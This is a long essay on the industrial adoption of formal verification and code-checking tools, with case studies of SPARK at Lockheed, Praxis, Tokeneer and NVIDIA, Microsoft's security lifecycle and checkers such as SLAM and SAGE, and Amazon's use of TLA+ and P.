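Lockheed paid for the development of the C-130J transport aircraft itself, so unlike the contractors under the Ada mandate, it would keep any savings. The aircraft's software had to satisfy both civil and military certifiers. Lockheed set out to show that high-integrity software need not cost more, and used SPARK for critical flight software. By its account, testing to the most demanding civil standard found very few errors and cost less than a fifth of the industry norm. Peter Amey of Praxis later reported that a British review of the aircraft's software found about a tenth as many remaining errors in SPARK code as in full Ada. The systems came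 from different suppliers, so differences between suppliers may explain some of that gap.

The MULTOS certificate authority issues the digital certificates that smart cards use to prove they are genuine. Anthony Hall and Roderick Chapman, two of the Praxis engineers who worked on it, reported in 2002 that it had about 100,000 lines of code, that the team produced 28 lines a day over the whole project, and that users found four faults in the first year. The team used SPARK only for the security-critical core and wrote the screens in C++, where an error would do less harm.

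iFACTS, which predicts aircraft paths and warns British controllers of conflicts, is the largest of these systems. It replaced paper strips at the Swanwick control centre in November 2011. It has more than 200,000 lines of SPARK, and the tool generated over 120,000 claims to show that they contain no run-time errors. *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* gives those numbers but no cost or defect count, so iFACTS is evidence that proof at the Silver level works on a large program, and not that it was cheap.

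### Tokeneer's zero defects

Tokeneer is the smallest of the projects and the best documented. The system checks a smart card and a fingerprint before unlocking the door to a secure room, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) paid Praxis to rebuild part of it. Industry regarded the higher levels of security certification as uneconomic, so the agency wanted to measure what meeting them would cost. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reports that three people working part-time took 260 person-days and wrote a core of 9,939 lines in SPARK.

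Coding and proof took 29% of the effort, while requirements, specification and design took 37%. The team also wrote 3,697 lines of supporting software in ordinary Ada, to good commercial standards, at 88 lines a day. The published rate for the core is 38 lines a day, but that includes the days spent on the supporting software. Without those days, the rate is about 46, so a line of proved code took roughly twice as much work as an ordinary one. This slightly overstates the difference, because the core's total includes all the project's management and requirements work.

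Independent testers simulated a year of use and found two failures within the project's scope, both omissions from the user manual. Barnes and colleagues therefore reported no defects in the code since delivery, but noted that no amount of testing could prove there were none.

The NSA released the whole project in 2008, and other people soon found errors in it. Spinellis (2008), in *A Look at Zero-Defect Code*, read a small part of the code and "was not impressed". Within an hour Spinellis had found a mistake in how the program records failures of its security log. Successfully deleting a file could erase the record of an earlier fault. A new run of the SPARK tools had already shown that a number in a settings file could overflow. Someone with the security officer's privileges could have used the overflow to crash the system with the door open. The original team had not used the tool to check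 for that kind of overflow, because the tools of the time were bad at proving that it couldn't happen.

By late 2009 the bug count had reached five, including one that barely qualified. That is still a low rate for nearly 10,000 lines, about 0.5 per thousand, but it is not comparable with Verdix's figures because it reflects unusually close scrutiny of the code, while Verdix's are based on customer reports.

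Researchers then wrote tests from the security requirements rather than the specification Praxis had used, and found nine kinds of odd behaviour. In one, an employee without permission to enter could walk in by accident, because the door stayed unlocked for a while after a colleague had gone through. The code may well have matched its specification in such cases, but the specification did not cover everything the system's users would want.

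Better tools have since reduced the manual work. In AdaCore's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018), engineers cut the number of checks that the tool could not prove from 234 to 39, and wrote a justification for each one that remained. AdaCore, which sells the tool, also chose and planted four security flaws, including a back door, and the tool caught them all.

### NVIDIA's choice

NVIDIA, the maker of graphics and AI chips, had written its critical firmware in C and C++ for years. Firmware is the low-level software built into a device, and its flaws are hard to correct once customers have the hardware. Sundaram writes in *Maximum Security Vision*, a post for NVIDIA, that the company adopted Ada and SPARK in some firmware to reduce human error in vehicles. AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* gives the fullest account of the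 decision. It is a vendor's case study, but it quotes NVIDIA's managers and engineers by name, some of whom admit to early doubts.

Daniel Rohrer, who ran software security at NVIDIA, disliked testing because a team could never tell when it had finished. The security team responded by proposing to stop using C. In the last quarter of 2018, a small group began converting two existing C programs to SPARK, one that authenticates the code on other security processors and one that resizes protected regions of memory. Within three months it had converted nearly all of both. NVIDIA's outside safety assessor then judged SPARK preferable to C and C++ for safety-critical work, provided the developers had enough training.

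The engineer Cameron Buschardt compared new SPARK modules with equivalent ones in C and found almost identical machine code and no difference in performance, partly because the proofs let the team leave the run-time checks off. SPARK's developers report that a SPARK cryptography library produced signatures more than three times as fast as the C library it was based on. But the C library was written to keep the code short, so it was easy to outperform.

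NVIDIA has not given a cost for the training. The trial team concluded that better security and cheaper verification offset the costs of getting started, and that those costs would shrink as expertise spread. Buschardt's first attempts at harder proofs were "disastrous". James Xu, a manager, had expected development to take twice as long as in C. He later called the delay "a minor annoyance", but only for small, well-isolated pieces of code. The number of trained developers rose from five at the end of 2018 to more than fifty by mid-2022, in a company of over 25,000 people.

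Customers asked for proof, though no regulator required it for much of this firmware. Buschardt said customers examined the company's security closely, and that being able to show them a proof shortened reviews and made the product easier to sell.

ISO 26262 is a safety standard for cars, and NVIDIA and AdaCore have published a process for meeting it with SPARK, up to the strictest level. Under NVIDIA's *Unit Verification*, code passes only if the proof tool reports no errors or warnings. Engineers may override a message they believe is a false alarm, but their written reasons must convince a reviewer. They must also justify switching proof off for any part of the code. NVIDIA's *Unit Design* says that some properties may take longer to prove than a project has time for, and the team must then verify them another way. According to NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262*, AdaCore supplies the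 evidence that its tools are fit for this use, which spares each customer the expense of producing it.

eeNews Europe's *Nvidia drives Ada and SPARK into driverless cars* notes that anyone may use or adapt the process for free, so other carmakers' suppliers can start with much of the paperwork done. They cannot assume it will be accepted. TÜV SÜD, a German certification firm, reviewed the first version, but NVIDIA's *Introduction* warns that this guarantees neither acceptance nor endorsement. The process also excludes any unit that mixes Ada with C, and it gives no guidance on moving old C code across, which is where many firms would have to begin.

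NVIDIA was still using SPARK in August 2025, when its engineers spoke at the security conference DEF CON. The talk's abstract, *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (DEF CON, 2025), says that each NVIDIA chipset contains 10 to 40 small processors designed by the company, and that NVIDIA had shipped over a billion of these processors. Those figures describe the system NVIDIA has to protect, but SPARK covers only selected modules, according to AdaCore's report of the talk. Those modules can call code in C or assembly. One of the speakers, Marko Mitic, recommended testing whatever a team cannot prove.

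### Why the market stayed small

Nearly all these numbers come from firms that sold the tools or the projects, or from customers who had chosen them. No project had a second team build the same system in C for comparison. The people were also unusual, because Praxis specialised in this work. Barnes and colleagues, who include NSA staff, ask whether anyone else could follow the method and say the learning curve is steep for many organisations. NVIDIA's experience is the best evidence that outsiders can learn it, but NVIDIA can afford to hire very good engineers and picked the code most likely to benefit.

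Even SPARK's developers write of "a few companies like NVIDIA" proving critical software with their tools. A firm that sells a phone app has no certifier demanding thousands of tests, so proof saves it little work, and its customers rarely read its code. The app's requirements may change every month, and each change can mean writing new contracts and repairing proofs. The same work on a flight computer that will be in service for thirty years saves effort every time an engineer has to verify the software again.

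## Crisis and automation: Microsoft's security programme and checking tools

After a series of worms (programs that spread between computers by themselves), Microsoft made security reviews compulsory for most of its products by the mid-2000s, even though it did not need a certifier's approval to sell Windows. In the same years, its researchers built checking tools that required much less of engineers than SPARK did.

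### Worms, a memo and a halt

In 2001, the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through flaws in Microsoft's products. They hit many customers at once, and SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft had to bus engineers to its support centre to keep up with the calls. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), an engineer recalls that the C++ compiler team began thinking about automatic defences. In October 2001, the team behind .NET, a set of programming tools, stopped development to train everybody and look for more flaws.

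On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all full-time staff a memo that made "Trustworthy Computing" the highest priority. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) attributes the memo to Code Red, Nimda and an earlier attack, "I Love You". Gates made a commercial argument, warning that people otherwise "simply won't be willing — or able" to use Microsoft's other work, in a passage quoted in Windows Central's *From a Bill Gates memo to an industry practice*. In the adoption condition, the worms had raised s, the share of the damage that Microsoft itself would bear.

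The Register, which reprinted the memo, suspected a publicity exercise. It pointed out that Microsoft stopped its email program from launching malicious attachments automatically only after years of public humiliation. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more welcoming, but in *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) he warned that progress towards trustworthy software is harder to measure than speed or a list of features.

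Microsoft halted development in February, taking more than 70 teams off their projects for security training, according to a timeline by eWeek. In March it delayed its next server system, which became Windows Server 2003. Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, reports that 8,500 engineers stopped writing new code to review the existing Windows code. Gates put the cost of the security effort at more than $100 million in six months, most of it from the halt. That is roughly $12,000 for each engineer, perhaps a month's pay and overheads. Microsoft could withstand the delay better than most firms because few of its customers could easily switch to another operating system.

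### A condition of release

A halt is hard to repeat for every product. By late 2003 the security team was turning the work into a routine called the Security Development Lifecycle, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software* reports that senior leaders agreed in 2004 to make it mandatory. Lipner and Howard (2005), writing from inside the programme in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, explain that the rule covered any software that would handle personal data, run in an organisation or connect to a network. Few products were exempt, and their example is a game for very young children.

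A product went through these stages:

1. At the planning stage, the product team asked the central security team for an advisor, who told it what security work it would have to finish before release.
2. During design, the team listed the ways an attacker could reach each component and decided how to block them. This is called threat modelling.
3. While writing the code, engineers ran static analysers, reviewed one another's work and tested the program with deliberately malformed input.
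4. Once the features were complete, the team made a concentrated search for flaws, in old code as well as new.
5. Two to six months before the product was finished, the central team carried out a Final Security Review. Reviewers questioned the product team and looked again at bugs it had dismissed as harmless. They also checked whether flaws recently reported in similar software applied to this product, and for a major release they tried to break in.

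Software could not ship without the review, but Lipner and Howard say that the review was meant to show the product team and top management how well the software would withstand attack, not simply to pass or fail it. So the security team could make a problem very hard to ignore, but management seems to have kept the power to hold back a product. If reviewers found a pattern of flaws, they expected the product team to return to the stage that had let the flaws through, as well as fix the ones on the list.

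This mandate was much harder to evade than the Pentagon's order to use Ada. A Pentagon manager who ignored the order without asking for a waiver left no record of it, whereas a Microsoft team had an advisor from the start, and the executives approving the release would have noticed a missing review. Microsoft also maintained its own software, so it kept the savings from issuing fewer patches, which a defence contractor usually did not. It gave teams tools, yearly training and people to ask for help. Steve Lipner, who helped create the lifecycle, says in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that the team did not want to impose "needless mandates" and required only what it knew would work.

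### Whether flaws fell

The early evidence is encouraging but limited. Lipner and Howard compared Windows 2000, built without the process, with Windows Server 2003, which went through most of it. Microsoft issued fewer serious security bulletins for the newer system in its first year. The number of bulletins also fell for a database product and an email server after each went through a security push. Microsoft's web server, which Code Red had exploited, needed one bulletin in the two years after its 2003 release.

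Lipner and Howard called it premature to draw firm conclusions. Microsoft counted its own bulletins, the samples were small, and there was no version of Windows Server 2003 built without the process for comparison. Some of the improvement came from switching features off. The web server's one bulletin concerned a component that Microsoft no longer installed by default, and the Final Security Review had changed many of the system's default settings. Switching off a feature protects customers as well as repairing it does, at least until they switch it on, but it is little evidence of the code's quality.

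The process also missed important flaws. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a memory error in Windows. Windows Server 2003 had the same error, although thousands of engineers had just reviewed its code. Memory errors still made up about 70% of Microsoft's flaws in 2019, some fifteen years after the lifecycle became mandatory. The total number of flaws may have fallen, but the constant share suggests that careful review of C and C++ was no better at removing memory errors than at removing other flaws.

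### Telling the checker how big the buffer is

Reviewing code by hand is slow, and Windows has tens of millions of lines. Microsoft had already bought a static analyser called PREfix, and it regularly ran PREfix and a faster relative, PREfast, on the whole Windows source. *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004) reports that the two tools found more than 12% of the bugs that engineers fixed before Windows Server 2003 shipped.

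Such tools have difficulty with C because a function often receives the address of a buffer (a block of memory for data) and its size as two separate values, and nothing in the language connects them. Microsoft's *A Brief Introduction to the Standard Annotation Language (SAL)* describes a program that reserves room for 200 characters and then calls a function to fill in 210. The ordinary compiler gives no warning. If a programmer adds a short note to the function marking its second value as the size of the buffer, the checker reports the overrun and can use the same note to check every other call to the function.

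For Windows Vista, Microsoft ordered its developers to annotate 100,000 such buffers. *Formal Specifications* (Das, 2006) reports that a tool wrote 40% of the annotations automatically, and that every 20 annotations exposed about one overrun. That implies some 5,000 overruns for 60,000 annotations written by hand, or 12 for each overrun, which is very little typing for each bug found. Developers went well beyond the order, annotating more than 500,000 parameters and fixing over 20,000 bugs. Das led work on these tools at Microsoft, so the figures come from the tools' own developers, though *Modular Checking for Buffer Overflows in the Large* (Hackett, Das and colleagues, 2005) reports similar results for one Microsoft product, where over 150,000 of 400,000 annotations were automatic. Microsoft's lifecycle rules, in *Appendix H*, then recommended a subset of the annotations for every product.

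These annotations are a simpler version of SPARK's contracts. Each records one fact about a function but not its purpose, and the checker isn't guaranteed to catch every error. In exchange, Microsoft could add them to its existing C and C++ code without rewriting it.

### How SLAM checks a driver

SLAM, a Microsoft Research project that began in 2000, went further and tried to prove that a C program obeys a rule. Its main use was on device drivers, the programs that connect Windows to printers, disks and other hardware. Take a driver that uses a lock, which stops two parts of the system from changing the same data at once:

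```c
if (x > 0) acquire(&lock);
copy_data();
if (x > 0) release(&lock);
```

The rule is that the driver must acquire and release the lock in strict alternation. This code obeys the rule as long as x stays the same in between. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* works through a similar example:

1. SLAM adds a monitor to the driver. The monitor records whether the driver holds the lock, and it signals an error if the driver releases a lock it does not hold or acquires one it already has.
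2. SLAM makes a simplified copy of the program, called an abstraction. The copy has the same branches and calls but only one variable, "locked", which is true or false. The value of x is gone, so at each "if" the copy may go either way.
3. A model checker explores every path through the copy. It finds one that skips the first line and runs the third, releasing a lock the driver never acquired.
4. SLAM tests that path against the real program. The path needs x to be above zero at the third line but not at the first. No value of x fits, so this is a false alarm.
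5. SLAM adds a second true-or-false variable, "x is above zero", to the copy and checks again. Now both branches must go the same way, and no path leads to an error.

The copy can do everything the real driver can do and more, so if the copy never breaks the rule, neither does the driver. If some value of x had fitted in step 4, SLAM would have reported a bug and shown the programmer the path to it.

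Step 5 made the method practical. Model checking usually requires an engineer to decide which details of a program matter, but SLAM uses each false alarm to identify a detail it left out. The loop can in principle run forever, but on large classes of drivers SLAM reached a definite answer more than 96% of the time.

### Why drivers were the right target

Most drivers run inside the core of Windows, so a bug in one can crash the whole computer, and the user blames Microsoft. Orgovan and Tricker traced about 85% of the Windows XP kernel crashes they studied to drivers. Driver bugs were therefore already hurting Microsoft, although other companies had written most of the faulty code.

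Drivers also suited the method. They are short by Windows standards, and most of the rules concern the order of calls rather than complicated data. Thousands of drivers use the same interface, so a rule written once can be used to check them all. Driver authors therefore didn't have to write specifications, the work that usually makes formal methods impractical. Static Driver Verifier, the product built around SLAM, needed only the driver's existing build script.

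People still had to write the rules and a simplified model of the rest of Windows for the driver to run against. A senior manager complained early on that "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." The team wrote guidelines for writing rules, and by the 2009 release with Windows 7, engineers and interns with no training in formal verification had written or revised about 150 of more than 210 rules. The designers of a new driver interface also changed parts of it when they found a rule hard to express.

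During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft ran the tool on its own drivers and on the sample drivers it gives to other companies. It ran the tool after all its other tests and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. At least 90% of the tool's reports were genuine. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* also reports that checking 100 drivers against 80 rules took about 30 hours on one eight-core machine, which is little compared with the engineering time needed to reproduce a rare crash.

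According to the same article, Microsoft had no reliable figures for bugs in other companies' drivers. This is a serious gap, because Ball and colleagues had called those drivers the most important factor in the stability of Windows. SLAM succeeded within narrow limits that its developers had chosen well, but it could not handle programs of hundreds of thousands of lines or code that runs in several threads at once.

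The tool needed more than a good method to get into Windows. Ball and colleagues found their first real bug in March 2001 and presented the work to Gates a year later. But the prototype had run on only about twenty drivers, and when the Windows division treated it as nearly finished, the project fell into what its developers call "chaos". The team had no testers and no agreed measure of success. A manager in the Windows division then helped them specify which drivers the tool had to handle, how fast it had to run, and how many false alarms were acceptable (one report in four). By early 2004 the division had six people working on it full-time. The first lesson Ball and colleagues draw is to offer a product group the solution to a problem it already has. They doubt they could ever have sold SLAM to the Windows division as a general analysis engine.

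### Finding the input that nobody tried

Fuzzing means feeding a program damaged or unusual input until it fails. Randomly changing an input file rarely tests code deep in the program. If an error occurs only when a particular 32-bit number equals 10, a random guess has about one chance in four billion of triggering it.

SAGE, another Microsoft tool, runs the program on a valid file and records the condition at every branch that depends on the file's contents. It then reverses one condition at a time and uses an automatic solver to find a file that would make the program take the other branch. In 2007 Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch for a flaw in the code that reads animated cursors. Extensive random fuzzing had missed the flaw. SAGE, starting from an ordinary cursor file and with no information about the format, produced a file that triggered it in under eight hours.

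*Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, 2016) reports that SAGE found a third of the bugs that file fuzzing turned up during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, so the other tools had probably missed most of these bugs. SAGE mainly required computer time, over 400 machine-years between 2007 and 2012. Engineers did not have to annotate anything or supply the source code, because SAGE works on the compiled program. However, it proves nothing about the paths it has not tried.

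### Two safe operating systems that never shipped

Microsoft also tried starting again in a safe language. In 2004 its researchers began building Singularity, a small operating system written almost entirely in a memory-safe dialect of C#. Because the language prevented one program from touching another's memory, Singularity did not need the processor's usual hardware barriers between programs. The run-time checks took about 5% of processor time, while hardware barriers took up to 38%. Its builders meant it as an experiment and said it was not a replacement for Windows, since it had no graphical interface and few applications.

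Midori was more ambitious. Joe Duffy, who led the work on its language and compilers, describes a complete system with its own web browser, all written in safe code except a small core. In *A Tale of Three Safeties*, Duffy (2015) says Midori's speed was competitive because the gains from better design elsewhere far outweighed the slowdown from the safety checks. Duffy published no measurements there, but Singularity's figures make the claim plausible.

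Microsoft nevertheless moved Midori's teams to other work between 2012 and 2014. Duffy (2015), in *Blogging about Midori*, says only that decisions about the technology "weren't entirely technology-driven, and sadly, not even entirely business-driven". Duffy's biggest regret was not making the code public from the start so that outsiders could judge it.

Internal politics may well have mattered, but moving customers to a new operating system would have been very hard anyway. People buy Windows largely for the programs and devices that work with it, and a new system has to replace or imitate all of them before it is useful to most customers. Static Driver Verifier avoided this problem by improving existing drivers. Some of Midori's ideas reached customers in the same way, as additions to C# and safety guidelines for C++, though Duffy found that fitting them into existing languages took delicate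 compromises and slowed them down. Microsoft later began using Rust for some Windows components, which also avoids replacing the whole system.

### Proved parts inside ordinary products

Fully proved code eventually entered Microsoft's products in small pieces. Microsoft Research and several partners started Project Everest in 2016 to build new versions of the software that secures web connections and prove them correct. Products outside Microsoft, including the Firefox browser, also adopted the project's cryptographic code. Cryptography suits proof unusually well because public standards specify exactly what each function must compute, and the functions seldom change.

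EverParse, which came out of the same project, generates parsers, the code that reads incoming messages and that attackers often target. An engineer describes the message format, and the tool produces C code and an automatic proof that the code is memory-safe and accepts exactly the messages the description allows. Its developers reported in 2022 that such code had replaced handwritten parsers for nearly 100 kinds of message in the Windows component that carries network traffic between virtual machines. Like SLAM's abstractions, the proof is hidden from the engineer who uses the tool.

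In 2025 Microsoft described similar work on SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library. Engineers are rewriting parts of it in Rust. A tool translates the Rust code into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the engineers then prove that the code matches the standard. They have less to prove than if they had started from C.

### The 2024 review

Microsoft's next crisis came from a failure that none of these tools addressed. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read the email of senior US officials, including the secretary of commerce. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, investigated and concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board cited Gates's memo and advised the company to consider delaying new features until security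 had improved substantially.

Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative in late 2023 and expanded it after the report. In May 2024 Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told staff to choose security over any conflicting priority, and the company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals. By April 2025 it reported that the work had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, and it had moved the service that signs consumer logins to better-protected machines. That is far more labour than the 2002 halt took, though Microsoft itself decides which work counts towards the total.

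Despite the new priority, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations in July 2025 through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first patches had failed to fully close the holes. SharePoint is written largely in C#, a memory-safe language, and the flaws lay in how it checked logins and handled data sent by users. The review board could not investigate because the Department of Homeland Security had dismissed its members that January.

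## Gains beyond safety: formal methods at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, began using formal methods in 2011 without being ordered to, needing certification or facing a crisis. Chris Newcombe, an AWS engineer, had designed or reviewed several successful systems but was dissatisfied with them because bugs persisted, and the worst kind could permanently destroy customers' data. The method Newcombe chose found such bugs. It also let teams speed up their systems in ways they would not otherwise have dared to try, which gave busy engineers a second reason to use it.

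### Two processes and a deleted plan

Newcombe chose TLA+, a language that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport created for describing designs, and its model checker, TLC. A TLA+ specification describes a system as a set of variables and the steps that can change them. It also states properties the system must satisfy, such as invariants, which must hold in every state the system can reach.

In October 2025, customers in one region could not connect to DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, for nearly three hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces this to a race condition, a bug that appears only when processes act in an unlucky order. In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, Demirbas (2025) reproduced the core of the bug. A smaller version goes as follows.

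A planner issues numbered plans, each listing the network addresses that customers should use. Two identical processes, called enactors, put the plans into effect. An enactor takes the next plan from a queue and applies it, which makes it the active plan. Then it cleans up by deleting any plan at least two versions older than the one it has just applied. In TLA+, the "apply" step and the invariant could look like this:

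```tla
Apply(e) ==
  /\ step[e] = "apply"
  /\ plan[e] \notin deleted
  /\ active' = plan[e]
  /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![e] = "clean"]
  /\ UNCHANGED <<plan, deleted, queue>>

NeverDeleteActive == active \notin deleted
```

The sign /\ means "and". The first two conditions let enactor e apply its plan only when it has reached that step and nobody has deleted the plan. A prime marks a variable's value after the step. In this step, e's plan becomes the active plan, and e moves on to cleaning up. The last line is the invariant that the active plan is never among the deleted ones.

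The specification does not say which enactor moves next, so TLC tries every possible order. One of them breaks the invariant:

1. Enactor 1 takes plan 1 and then stalls.
2. Enactor 2 takes plan 2, applies it and cleans up. Plan 1 is only one version older, so it survives.
3. Enactor 2 takes plan 3 and applies it.
4. Enactor 1 resumes and applies plan 1, which replaces plan 3.
5. Enactor 2 cleans up after plan 3 and deletes plan 1, which is now two versions too old. But plan 1 is the active plan, so customers have no addresses to connect to.

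The engineer can then change the design and run the check again. The result depends on how finely the engineer divides the design into steps. Demirbas's first draft treated an enactor's whole job as a single step that nothing could interrupt, so it contained no race. The check is exhaustive only for the sizes the engineer chose, here two enactors and three plans.

### A data-loss bug 35 steps deep

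*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, by Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015), describes how the method spread. Newcombe at first ignored formal methods because, like most of the industry, Newcombe believed they worked only on tiny problems. Newcombe reconsidered after the researcher Pamela Zave used a similar language, Alloy, to find serious bugs in a well-known design from MIT. But Newcombe's colleagues had almost no time to try something new, so they didn't try the method until one of them needed it.

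That colleague was Tim Rath, who had designed the way DynamoDB copies data between data centres and recovers from failures. Rath had already tested the code while a simulated network lost, repeated and reordered messages, run it for long periods under heavy load, and written informal proofs that exposed several early bugs. Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. Running on ten servers, TLC found that DynamoDB could lose data if a particular series of failures and recoveries overlapped with other work. The shortest sequence that produced the bug had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug, and Rath was convinced that more of these checks would not have found it.

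A 35-step accident can matter at Amazon because its services are so busy that very unlikely events happen regularly. S3, its file storage service, was handling 1.1 million requests a second by 2013. At that rate, an event with a one-in-a-trillion chance on each request happens about every ten days.

An earlier version of the article, *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014), lists what six of the specifications achieved.

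| System | Part specified | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Moving data in the background | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first attempt to fix it |
| DynamoDB | Copying data and tracking which servers belong to a group | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Shared data structure | 223 | More confidence, but missed a bug |
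| Internal lock manager | Copying data and changing the set of servers | 318 | 1 bug, and confirmed an aggressive optimisation |

The missed bug was a liveness failure, meaning that the system might never do something it should eventually do, such as answer a request. The engineers had not used TLC to check for this kind of failure.

By 2015 Amazon had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and seven teams were using it. Engineers from entry level to principal had learned it and obtained useful results in two to three weeks, some of them on evenings and weekends. Bogdan Munteanu, for example, spent two weeks learning the language and specifying an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. The model checker, TLC, found the bug in seconds. It then showed that the fix the team had already designed and reviewed did not work.

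### "Debugging Designs"

After DynamoDB, Newcombe and colleagues had a success to show other engineers, but they expected the name of the method to put people off. They called their presentation "Debugging Designs", because engineers think about debugging far more than about verification, and described TLA+ as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code". At first they avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof", and did not mention that TLA stands for Temporal Logic of Actions.

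A team working on S3 asked for help immediately after the presentation. It had a new network algorithm, documented in large, complicated diagrams, and had considered writing its own program to try every possible execution. TLA+ made that program unnecessary. Fan Zhang wrote two versions of a specification over a couple of weeks, found two bugs and then used the specification to try out new features and optimisations.

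Management stepped in only after this, recommending TLA+ to the other S3 teams. By 2015 executives were encouraging teams to write TLA+ specifications for new features and major design changes, and managers were setting aside engineering time for TLA+ in their annual plans. Few people will learn a new method outside working hours, so the scheduled time removed an obstacle unrelated to the tool's quality.

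Byron Cook, who had worked on Microsoft's driver checker, founded Amazon's automated reasoning group in 2015 and took a similar approach. In an interview with Software Engineering Daily (2026), Cook recalls a colleague's advice to deliver something useful every three to six months, and perhaps not to mention the larger goal. Projects that the group could divide into such steps did well, while the others stalled until the first successes had built enough trust to revive them.

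### Faster software, built faster

Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who helped write the 2015 article, argues that checking a design before writing code speeds a team up, even though the check itself takes time. In software, design and construction usually happen together, so a mistake in the design often means rewriting code. Changes also become far more expensive once customers use a system, because they come to depend on every detail of its behaviour, including details nobody promised them. Brooker (2024) concludes in *Formal Methods* that engineers who build large distributed systems without formal methods are probably wasting time and money.

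Brooker does not extend this to all software. The requirements for a website or for pricing rules change constantly and are often matters of opinion, so a precise early design may be out of date before it brings any benefit. A database's central requirement, that it must not lose data, will be the same in ten years.

The other gain is faster programs. A safe but slow design often makes processes wait for one another, and engineers hesitate to remove a wait when they cannot be sure what would go wrong. With a specification, they can remove it and run the checker. Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, give the example of Aurora, another Amazon database. When an Aurora transaction involves several machines, the machines have to agree before it becomes permanent. By modelling this protocol, the team learned how to cut the exchange from two network round trips to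 one and a half, or from four messages in a row to three.

The largest figure is for RSA, a widely used encryption method. Engineers optimised Amazon's RSA code for the company's Graviton 2 processor, raising throughput by up to 94%, and proved the optimised code correct. According to *Isabelle/HOL*, an Amazon article on proof tools, the code was delicate and nobody could have tested it exhaustively. In AWS's *An unexpected discovery*, Cook writes that changes to cryptographic code had often needed months of review before release.

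Cook's article gives two more examples. Engineers used to update S3's index, which records where everything is stored, only three or four times a year because each change needed so much care and testing. With a formal specification, they could update it every one to two months. Amazon also runs a program that decides whether each request to its cloud is permitted, over 1.2 billion times a second. It replaced that program with a proved version that runs 50% faster.

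In each case, engineers had the idea for the faster code, and the checking made them confident enough to use it. Some of the gains might have come without proof. The permission program, for instance, was about 15 years old, and a rewrite might have been faster anyway. But that confidence is worth a lot to a company that would otherwise leave slow code alone or spend months reviewing the replacement.

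All these gains count towards B in the adoption condition. Amazon keeps the savings from a faster program on every machine that runs it, so it has a reason to check its designs even if it gives little weight to its customers' losses.

### The engineers who struggled

As TLA+ spread beyond the first teams, many engineers found it hard to learn and use productively. Brooker and Desai attribute this to TLA+ looking more like mathematics than like the programming languages most developers know.

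That seems to contradict the two to three weeks reported in 2015, but the early users were mostly volunteers with a hard problem to solve. In *TLA+ at AWS*, Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023) write that an engineer typically hears about TLA+, learns it alone, fixes a design and moves on. They found more than 100 TLA+ models in Amazon's code but called the use "sporadic", and asked whether survival bias had skewed the stories of quick learning. People who gave up early would not have left a model to count.

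Amazon turned to a language called P. P's *Case Studies* traces it to Microsoft, where a team used it to build USB drivers for Windows 8. Amazon has developed it since 2019. An engineer writes a P model as a group of state machines that exchange messages. In the DynamoDB example, each enactor would be a machine that is idle, applying a plan or cleaning up, and it would start work when it received a message with a new plan. This way of thinking is familiar to most Amazon developers, who already build systems out of services that exchange messages. A model checker then explores the possible orders of events, much as TLC does.

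The best-known use of P was in a change to S3. Until December 2020, a program that saved a new version of a file and read it straight back could get the old version, because Amazon guaranteed only that S3's copies would agree eventually. Amazon then began to guarantee that a read always returns the latest write. To do this, the S3 team had to make difficult changes to the protocols around the index while S3 stayed in service. It modelled all the core protocols in P, which exposed several design bugs early and let the team include optimisations it would otherwise have considered risky. Brooker and Desai don't say how many bugs there were or how long the modelling took.

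### From the design to the running code

Engineers who hear about TLA+ usually ask how they can know that the code matches the checked design. Newcombe and colleagues answered in 2015 that they "do not know". They still thought checking the design was worthwhile, because code that correctly implements a flawed design will still have the flaw.

Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained the October 2025 outage in a talk (automatic transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). DynamoDB had formal models of many of its parts but not of the system that managed its addresses. When the team built one after the outage, they found that the original design was correct and that small later changes to the code had introduced the race condition that caused the outage. As Surfing Complexity (2025) points out, a model made at the design stage would not have caught it. The team's model was still useful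 for checking the repair, which Amazon had installed worldwide by October 28, eight days after the outage.

Amazon has worked on this gap in two ways. In 2023 it built PObserve, which checks a running system's logs against a P specification. If the logs showed an enactor deleting the active plan, for example, PObserve would report a violation. It works both in testing and in production. But it can check only what has already happened, so a rare race condition might go undetected until it causes an outage.

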